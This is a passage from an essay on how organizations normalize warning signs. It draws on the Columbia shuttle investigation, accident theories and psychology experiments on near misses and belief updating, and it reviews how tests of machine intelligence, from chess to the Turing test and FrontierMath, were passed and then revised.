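- Ham believed that nothing could be done about serious damage in orbit, and that turning Columbia for the cameras would interrupt its experiments.
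- They assumed that the pictures would be too coarse to help, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see.

The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for images. They could not do so without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the images to find that out. As on the night before Challenger's launch, the people who feared danger had to prove it. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

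On 24 January the managers heard a spoken summary of the damage analysis, including a remark that there was a lot of uncertainty in it. Ham confirmed that the damage meant only tile repairs, and the minutes left the discussion out. Three days later a group of engineers, including Rocha, told their own manager that they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue. The engineers and the managers both underestimated the danger, but most of the engineers still wanted pictures so they could check.

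Checking for damage might have saved the crew. NASA later calculated that with round-the-clock work Atlantis could have been ready to launch by 10 February, while Columbia's supplies would have lasted until 15 February. The Board called a rescue "challenging but feasible", provided that managers had known of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, the day they cancelled the imaging.

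### The organizational causes

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the way NASA managed the shuttle was "as much a cause" as the foam. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's statement of causes, which lists years of tight resources, schedule pressure, shifting priorities and the habit of treating the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental. Unlike an airline, which expects its aircraft to behave as they did before, a test programme treats every surprise as information about the vehicle.

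Challenger had exposed many of the same weaknesses 17 years and 87 missions earlier. "It didn't get fixed last time," Board member Steven Wallace told reporters, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. After 1986 NASA moved control of the shuttle from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters, so that one centre's interests would not dominate, and set up a safety office there. In 1996 it moved control back to Houston and handed most daily shuttle work to a contractor, United Space Alliance. The safety office survived, but the safety staff at Houston got their funding from the programmes they were checking. During Columbia's flight they attended the meetings but raised no challenge, and O'Connor deferred to the shuttle's managers on whether to request images. The Board wanted an independent technical authority to take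 over such decisions.

The launch pace had also gradually risen again. The Board estimated that the flights planned for late 2003 and early 2004 would have needed as much preparation as those just before the Challenger accident.

Two comparisons within NASA are more informative than the list of causes. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris from a booster struck Atlantis. The next day, controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. A tile had come off, and the commander believed that only a thick aluminium plate behind it had prevented a burn-through. Columbia had no robot arm on its last flight, but managers also turned down pictures from the ground. This fits the idea that vigilance fades with time after an accident.

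The other comparison is from the summer of 2002, when NASA grounded the whole fleet over cracks in the engines' fuel lines, even though doing so used up the rest of its schedule margin. The Board thought NASA handled that problem well. Because the cracks were new and the foam was familiar, habit probably explains more of the foam decisions than schedule pressure alone. With only one case on each side, this is only suggestive.

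The Board's use of Vaughan's theory supports the theory less than it seems to. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. Her reading of Columbia may well be right, but it is not an independent test of her reading of Challenger.

### Cases chosen by their outcome

Nobody convenes a commission when an organization tolerates an anomaly for decades and nothing happens. By 2002 the shuttle was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it. Two accepted problems, one with O-rings and one with foam, led to its two disasters. Without searching the files on the other accepted problems, we can't tell whether they contain similar memos and the same reassuring phrases, or whether the O-ring and foam files stand out.

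Suppose 1,000 organizations run hazardous technologies, and 900 of them tolerate anomalies. In some period, nine of those 900 and one of the other 100 have a disaster. Investigators will find tolerated anomalies in nine of the ten cases, although the disaster rate is 1% in both groups and tolerance made no difference. To show that tolerance is dangerous, a researcher has to know how common it is among organizations that had no disaster. The accident examples that Barkett and colleagues apply to AI companies have the same weakness.

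Hindsight adds a second distortion. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who learned how an event ended thought that ending had been more likely, and mostly didn't realize that knowing it had affected their judgment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the October 2002 strike was, "in retrospect", a "strong signal". At the time, the gouge it left in a booster's insulation was one of many reported cases of debris damage.

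The Board itself nearly misread a pattern. Five of the seven known bipod losses happened on Columbia, which at first looked like a trend that NASA should have caught. The Board then realized that Columbia had carried a camera pointing at the tank since its early flights, so its losses were more likely to be photographed. NASA had pictures of the bipod from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30.

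Records written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight, and the Columbia files contain many. The photo group's recommendation, O'Connor's objection, Rocha's emails and Ham's verdict of "lousy" all predate the accident. They show that people already saw the weakness in the argument for flying, but not how often NASA staff sent equally worried emails about problems that turned out to be harmless.

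Studies of other industries have not filled the gap. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covered 33 papers, selected from 147 found in four databases. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about chemical plants, oil and gas, nuclear power and similar industries, and the rest about railways, aviation, firefighting and other work. The same themes recurred: production pressure, weak leadership, badly designed procedures, workplace culture, and above all the lack of bad consequences after a shortcut. For example, clinicians disconnected patients' monitors before the end of an operation to free the room sooner, and train drivers on some routes passed caution signals constantly and never saw a clear one.

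The review could not measure how often tolerated deviations end in harm, how much each factor contributes, or which remedies work. Twenty-one of the papers used secondary data, and many were conceptual essays. One researcher coded the papers, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The central finding is also partly circular, because Vaughan's definition already includes the absence of harm and the review selected papers that used her concept.

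However, one paper in the review held that shortcuts in process industries rarely cause serious safety problems, and others described nurses and doctors who broke rules to spare patients discomfort. In medicine, withholding a treatment can be as deadly as giving the wrong one, so deviating from procedure does not always increase the danger. The review shows that people in many industries recognize the pattern, but it cannot show how dangerous the pattern is.

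### Normal accidents and high reliability

If organizations can learn to avoid disaster, then Challenger and Columbia were failures of management. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that organizations always can. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw or can see at the time, and tight coupling means that events follow one another too fast, with too little slack, for anyone to step in.

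Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Perrow thought better management could not remove the problem, because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs operators who are free to improvise and also strict central control, and no organization can fully provide both.

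From the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that seemed to be exceptions. They spent long periods with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear power station and on US Navy aircraft carriers. They found leaders who put safety first, people who checked one another's work, constant training, and authority that passed to whoever knew most when problems arose. In one well-known episode, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, then publicly commended the sailor.

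The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured the high-reliability view, because the forces had ample money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid a mistake. Sagan found a long series of close calls, although no weapon had gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota set off a sabotage alarm after shooting at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence. At a Wisconsin airfield, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

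Some safeguards were themselves dangerous. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there so that, if communications failed, its crew could confirm that the missile-warning radar still existed. If it had crashed on the base, commanders in the United States might have mistaken the explosion for the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military organizations often learned little from such events, because they hid them or took the safe outcome as proof that the system worked. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

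La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organization guarantees safety, only that some organizations do far better than one would expect. The reply is fair, and it makes the dispute hard to settle. Perrow's theory does not predict when the inevitable accident will happen, and the high-reliability view allows for an occasional one. Decades without a disaster therefore do little to show which view is right, just as 24 safe flights did little to show whether the engineers or the managers had the better estimate for the shuttle. The Berkeley group also had a selection problem, the reverse of the inquiries', because it chose organizations for not having failed.

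The shuttle accidents fit Perrow's theory poorly. Engineers had photographed and discussed both defects for years, so no hidden combination of faults took NASA by surprise. The accidents better fit the view of the British sociologist Barry Turner, whom Sedlar and colleagues contrast with Perrow. Turner held that warning signs nearly always build up before a disaster and that people can act on them.

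Near misses are far more common than disasters, so counting them could show which organizations are getting safer, but only if people keep reporting them. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Dillon, Rogers and others that counted the anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission. The number fell over successive missions before Challenger, and again before Columbia. Dillon's team thought staff had stopped regarding familiar problems as anomalies. NASA also fixed some problems in those years, and the count alone can't separate the two causes.

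## Experiments on near misses, gradual change and biased updating

Accident inquiries study only disasters, so they cannot show how people would have judged the same risky decision if it had ended differently. Experimenters can describe one decision to several groups and change only the ending, or compare slow change with sudden change while the danger stays the same. But most participants are students or people recruited online, the tasks last minutes, and some well-known results have failed to replicate, meaning that repeating the experiment did not give the same result. In Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* (2026), psychologists predicted that only 55% of recent studies in top journals would replicate.

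### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. Short of time, the manager had skipped a peer review and a check on a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. The rest read that the sun was in an unfavourable position and the mission failed.

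Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager of the failed mission differently from both. But the managers of the lucky and failed missions had made the same decisions about a spacecraft with the same flaw. Their outcomes differed only because of the position of the sun, so a fair judge would have rated them alike. Both students and NASA staff made this mistake.

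Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described it in 1988, using cases such as a surgeon's decision to operate on a patient who then lived or died. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both endings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and showed each person one ending, so nobody could compare the two. The outcome still affected the ratings. The evidence that outcomes also affect moral judgment is weaker. Francesca Gino and two colleagues reported in 2010 that they did, but FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat one of their studies, which failed in 2025.

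Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operated a Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. According to *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article they wrote with Peter Madsen, the forecast was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Three quarters of the people who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

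Some of that difference could be sensible. Suppose a driver thinks the 40% figure may be wrong and considers 40% and 10% equally likely. The chance of three safe drives through storms is 22% at the higher rate and 73% at the lower one. After three safe drives, the driver should put about 77% on the lower rate, which cuts the expected risk from 25% to 17%. If the driver fully trusts the 40% figure, three safe drives should not change the estimate.

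Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not account for their results. People with near-miss information felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, an organization that asks its staff only for probabilities could miss the change, because people can become more willing to take the risk while their estimates stay the same.

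The same team (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) later found, in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, that people who read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of the general public and of people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

A near miss can also alarm people, depending on how they interpret it. A household that sat out a storm unharmed may remember that the house held, or that the tree next door flattened a parked car. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and protected themselves more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable"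 near misses. They found the same pattern in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. A company whose last safeguard stops an AI agent from doing harm could truthfully report either that its safeguards worked or that all but one of them failed. These experiments suggest that the wording would affect what readers did next.

de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, noted that the earlier findings on hurricanes came from hypothetical scenarios. They studied a real one. In 2019 interviewers telephoned 871 Florida residents in flood-prone areas over the five days when forecasters expected Dorian, then a Category 5 storm, to strike the state. It never made landfall there. Several months later, 255 of the same households answered again and reported less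 worry about flooding. This fits the laboratory result, but worry would probably fall once any storm had gone, and the survey had no comparison group to show how much of the drop came from the lucky escape. Only 12% of the people contacted for the first survey took part, and they were older and richer than their neighbours.

### Change in small steps

Normalization of deviance also implies that people will accept a large departure from a standard if they reach it gradually. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested this with pictures of a jar of pennies. In their first study, 76 participants approved or rejected somebody's estimate of the money in the jar for each of a series of pictures. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

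The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups therefore judged identical estimates in the last six rounds. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that saw the sudden jump approved 24%.

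Approvers had a conflict of interest, like auditors whose clients pay them. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but one in ten approvals was checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate that was too far off therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so money alone gave approvers little reason to do it.

In a second study, 74 people judged the first two $14 estimates and then guessed the contents of the jar themselves. The gradual group approved 43% of the estimates, compared with 12% in the other group, and its own guesses averaged $11.14 rather than $10.23. The slow rise apparently changed what people thought they saw, but not enough to make $14 look right. The published test of the approval rates wrongly treats the two percentages as counts out of 100 judgments each, but the difference is still large with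 the actual numbers.

Max Bazerman, one of the two researchers, wrote in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement is on the page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* at Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators account for their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, and it did not confirm the original. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, there is overwhelming evidence that Gino committed fraud in other research, which Gino denies. The allegations about other research do not show that the 2009 data were false, but the failed replication is reason enough not to rely on those data.

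Studies of people's own misconduct have produced conflicting results on whether small wrongs lead to larger ones. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, reported that they do, because people found ways to excuse each step. In four experiments for *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues found the reverse. Participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so immediately than after engaging in minor corruption, possibly because one large wrong is easier to justify than a series of small ones.

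All of this research is about dishonesty, which makes it an awkward test of Vaughan's theory, because the engineers who accepted O-ring erosion believed, after doing the calculations, that it was safe. The theory does not depend on the penny-jar experiment, but people should not cite that experiment as laboratory proof of normalization of deviance.

Research on climate change offers better evidence that gradual change is easy to underrate. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed people the record of a warming town. Some saw a chart of its temperature, and others saw whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends. Across 799 participants, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher, which puts the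 average person in the lake group above about 66% of the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more. The result was similar with real lake and temperature data.

Their follow-up work suggested that people see a sudden break in a yes-or-no record even when the underlying change is smooth. The finding held up in several of the team's own experiments. However, participants saw many years of data at once, while officials see events as they happen, and the experiments measured opinions about impact rather than decisions.

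A capability threshold similarly turns a rising test score into a record of lines crossed and not crossed. This may be one benefit of thresholds. But the sudden break that participants saw was an illusion, so a yes-or-no format can also make people overestimate how much has changed.

### Categories that move

Sometimes people's standards become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers gradually cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% for some participants, those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even if they were warned about the effect or paid to stay consistent. The same thing happened with threatening faces and with research proposals that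 participants judged as members of an ethics board. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants started rejecting innocuous ones.

This looks like the opposite of normalization of deviance, and it might explain why the crew of a well-run aircraft carrier treats one lost tool as an emergency. But when the researchers made blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue. If warning signs from AI models become more frequent, people may stop counting the weaker ones as warnings.

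In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues reproduced the result with dots when participants got no feedback. When participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, the effect reversed, and they became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue as blue dots grew rare. NASA's situation was arguably closer to this second version, since each safe landing seemed to confirm that the last anomaly had been harmless. This might help explain why anomaly counts fell before both shuttle accidents, but the comparison is speculative because a safe landing is much poorer feedback than being told the right answer.

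In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether reading about advances in AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. They first identified attributes that people thought AI shared with humans, such as using logic and remembering things, and attributes that people thought were distinctively human, such as having a personality or holding moral beliefs. Some participants then read about advances in AI, while others read about something unrelated, such as the remarkable abilities of trees. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human.

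Of these experiments, this one comes closest to goalpost-moving over AI. It resembles the old complaint of AI researchers that a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it. But the participants had not committed themselves to a test or a promise, so they lost nothing by changing their ratings. They also weren't asked about danger. Someone could decide that morality matters more to being human than logic does and still take the risks of a highly logical machine seriously.

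### Good news, bad news and slow updating

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan, seems to provide direct evidence of motivated updating. They asked 19 people to estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as developing Alzheimer's disease, and then told them how common each one was among people like them. When participants estimated their chances again, they changed their estimates more if the figure was lower than their first estimate (good news) than if it was higher (bad news).

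Critics replied that the method confuses people's estimates of their own risk with their estimates of the average risk. Consider a fit non-smoker who believes that 40% of people will get heart disease but puts the personal risk at 10%. The researchers reveal that the true average is 30%. This is good news, since the disease is less common than the non-smoker thought. By Bayes' rule, the personal estimate should fall to about 7%. The original method treats the 30% figure as bad news because it is higher than 10%, and so records the fall as a failure to accept bad news.

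Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues, in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), simulated perfectly rational people and showed that the method could make them look optimistic. In five experiments, they also found no optimistic updating once they compared participants with the Bayesian answer. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry survived several corrections. Jason Burton, Harris and colleagues, in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), found the same asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism could not have caused it.

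Economists have studied the question differently, giving people signals of known reliability so that the correct update can be calculated exactly. David Eil and Justin Rao reported in 2011 that people who learned how they ranked on intelligence and attractiveness followed Bayes' rule more closely when the news was good. But Alexander Coutts, in *Good news and bad news are still news* (2019), found that people updated in much the same way whether the news was about themselves, money or something that didn't matter to them.

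The evidence for a general bias against bad news is therefore weak. Coutts's participants had little money or reputation at stake, so the results don't rule out that executives discount bad news about their own products. But a claim that a particular company does this needs evidence about that company.

Conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little in either direction, has firmer support. In a classic task by the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is 97%, because each of the four extra red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3. Daniel Benjamin's review *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019)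 found that people usually underreacted in decades of such experiments, and more severely with larger samples.

Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025) that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. This complicates the worry that people will dismiss each small sign of AI risk. Someone asked for a probability after one minor incident may well overreact to it, and the error may instead lie in how people combine the evidence from a long series of incidents.

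People also find it hard to abandon a decision they made themselves. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive funding one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. He told some students in each group that the division had since done badly, then asked everyone how much of a further $20 million they would give it. Those who had chosen a failing division gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave $8 million to $9 million.

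Staw thought that people were justifying their earlier choice. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in *Preference-based escalation* (2009), offered a simpler explanation. People who pick a division usually do so because they think it is better, and may still think so after one bad report, whereas many of those who inherit the choice never agreed with it. In their study, this difference in preference accounted for the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found only partial support for Staw's result. Both explanations predict that people at an AI developer who chose a strategy will be slower than newcomers to give it up, but only Staw's implies that they are fooling themselves.

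### From participants to companies and governments

These effects could be smaller or larger in a company than in an experiment. A company's staff can argue with one another, consult specialists and look up what they decided last year. Discussion helps most when people make different mistakes, so it helps less with a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as judging a decision by its result. NASA staff judged the lucky manager much as students did, which suggests that expertise is not enough to remove this mistake.

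Participants in the penny-jar study stood to gain a few cents by approving a false estimate, while a release decision at an AI company can involve billions of dollars. Sums that large could weaken these effects by giving people a reason to check carefully, or strengthen them by giving people a reason to want a particular answer. None of these experiments can show which influence is stronger.

The experiments also don't reproduce what happens over years as new people join an organization. An engineer who joined NASA in the mid-1990s arrived when repairing foam damage was already routine, and never had to accept it step by step. This kind of drift requires no bias, since each newcomer sensibly treats current practice as normal. An hour in a laboratory cannot capture it, so the experiments may understate how far an organization's standards can shift.

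These experiments are even weaker evidence about governments. Legislators answer to voters, parties and lobbyists, and may fail to act on a slow-moving danger for reasons unrelated to how they perceive it. The lake experiment shows that a yes-or-no record makes a stronger impression on individuals than a curve, but it did not test whether anyone votes or legislates differently as a result.

The near-miss experiments support the modest conclusion that an organization cannot count on its staff to treat a lucky escape as a warning unless somebody presents it as one. The sizes of the laboratory effects should not be carried over to organizations. The rover experiment, for example, does not show that near misses make an AI company several times more likely to release a risky model. The researchers have also begun testing ways to help staff notice near misses.

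Unlike the people judging penny jars, organizations have the advantage of a written record of the original standard. But NASA's written rule against debris from the tank was still in force when foam struck Columbia.

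## The record of shifting tests for artificial intelligence

Santoro and Monin's participants had never said what a machine would have to do to change their minds. Several writers on artificial intelligence had stated such criteria in print, and machines later met those criteria, so the writers' statements before and after can be compared.

Pamela McCorduck, an early historian of artificial intelligence, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, a "chorus of critics" objected that this did not count as thought. *The AI effect today* (2025) quotes her remark as an early description of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

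The best-known summary is a remark attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." In *CV*, a page about his career, Tesler gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dates it to about 1970. He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. If intelligence is whatever machines haven't done, no test can show that a machine is intelligent, because any task a machine completes no longer counts as requiring intelligence.

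To show that someone moved the goalposts, one needs an earlier claim by the same person. A critic who said in 1997 that playing chess was not thinking may never have said that it was, so many critics saying this does not show that any of them changed position.

### Chess and Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. Programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to the passage when IBM's Deep Blue was in the news. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he recalled finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he said hindsight might be deceiving him.

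Deep Blue won the opening game of its February 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov went on to win that match, and Deep Blue didn't beat him over a full match until May 1997, more than a year after Hofstadter had given up on chess as a sign of thought.

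Hofstadter had a good reason for what looks like goalpost-moving. He had expected a champion program to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Still, the failed prediction should have made people less sure that they could tell which tasks need general intelligence. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted to a similar mistake, having told his students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He also noticed many people rushing to assure others that Deep Blue was not intelligent. He argued that saying it doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

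The next test was Go. In July 1997, George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. He quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) wrote that people had not thought such games essential to building an intelligent agent, since most humans play them badly and are no less intelligent for it. Davis was being consistent, but Hofstadter and Johnson had both once attached more importance to these games.

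### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his "imitation game" in 1950. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by then people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

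In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 284 people, some psychology students and the rest recruited online, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator messaged a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a shy 19-year-old who uses slang and knows a lot about the internet but little else.

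| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona did worse than chance. Turing's 70% was a forecast, not a pass mark, but both newer models met it even without the persona, with interrogators right 64% and 62% of the time. ELIZA and GPT-4o did not meet it. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a later trial in Finnish, predicted that the language and culture would make imitation harder. Judges got 17 games right and 16 wrong, and were undecided on three, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine.

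Turing's first prediction therefore came true about 25 years late, but his second has not. Jones and Bergen concluded that the imitation game measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Only 12% of interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Yet the main objection to the test, that people are poor judges because they see minds in simple machines, dates from the 1960s, so many who now decline to call GPT-4.5 intelligent would have said beforehand that passing wouldn't change their view.

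The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, gives a clearer example of moving on to a new test. He says that ChatGPT passed the Turing test in 2022 "by common consent", although older models in three-party trials had been caught more than 90% of the time, and he attributes the pass to "statistics" rather than machine intelligence. In 2023 he and his colleagues half-jokingly proposed a successor, the Birch Test, which requires an AI to produce, without human steering, a precise conjecture interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He says no AI has yet passed it with a major conjecture.

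### Three reasons for dropping a test

People give up on a test that a machine has passed for one of three reasons:

- The machine used a shortcut, meaning a method that does not need the ability the test was supposed to measure. If so, its score should fall when somebody rewrites the questions to block the shortcut.
- The test leaked, so that the machine met the questions, or close relatives of them, in its training data. If so, it should do worse on questions that nobody outside the test's makers has seen.
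- The machine passed fairly, and people refused the conclusion they had said would follow.

Revising a test is justified if a machine passed it by using a shortcut or leaked test material. If the machine passed fairly, rejecting the conclusion the test was meant to support is goalpost-moving, unless the pass also showed that the conclusion never followed from the test, as Deep Blue's chess victory did. A useful check is whether the objection was on record before the machine succeeded.

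### Winograd schemas: a shortcut and a leak

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test than Turing's. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. The machine gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right only half the time. Levesque and his colleagues thought that passing would require common sense about things like objects and containers, and they hoped that a machine that passed would be able to act intelligently in general.

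At a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58%. In May 2019, Kocijan and four colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set with a language model trained on large amounts of text. Another team reached 90.1% that November.

Kocijan and colleagues report an analysis by Yanai Elazar and others, which found that the standard scoring was lax, that clues remained in the sentences despite efforts to remove them, and that models had learned some of the relevant knowledge from their huge training texts. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, existing models scored significantly lower. Models that picked the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation.

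Before any machine did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, several people had predicted that one would. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis, who was writing many of the schemas, to warn that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. He had apparently learned from chess that a machine can pass a narrow test without having the wider ability the test was meant to measure. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did much of the work.

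Dropping the test was therefore reasonable, and its creators admitted that both of their assumptions had been false. But Elazar's analysis covered models that researchers had trained specifically on this kind of question. Kocijan and colleagues say that it does not apply to the later successes of models without such training, so it is not evidence that models from 2026 lack common sense. The test's creators also conceded that if they had demanded explanations, they would probably have written about how hard explanations are to grade. This suggests that they would have found some reason to doubt almost any single test.

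### From the olympiad to FrontierMath Tier 4

Yang-Hui He recalls that in 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, and that mathematicians took it as a joke. DeepMind's systems then scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is silver-medal standard, and 35 in 2025, which is gold. In July 2025 He joked to audiences that AI was about as good as the mathematician Terence Tao had been at twelve, and that they should start to worry when it matched Tao at sixteen. By November 2026 he called both jokes outdated, but he still didn't think mathematicians were about to lose their jobs.

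It was fair to look for harder problems after the olympiad because, as Epoch AI pointed out, the best systems in 2025 solved every problem except the one rated hardest. Epoch AI had already launched its own test, FrontierMath, in November 2024, with hundreds of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that no model solved more than 2% of them. Tao said that in the near term, solving them would take an expert in the area or a semi-expert working with AI and other software.

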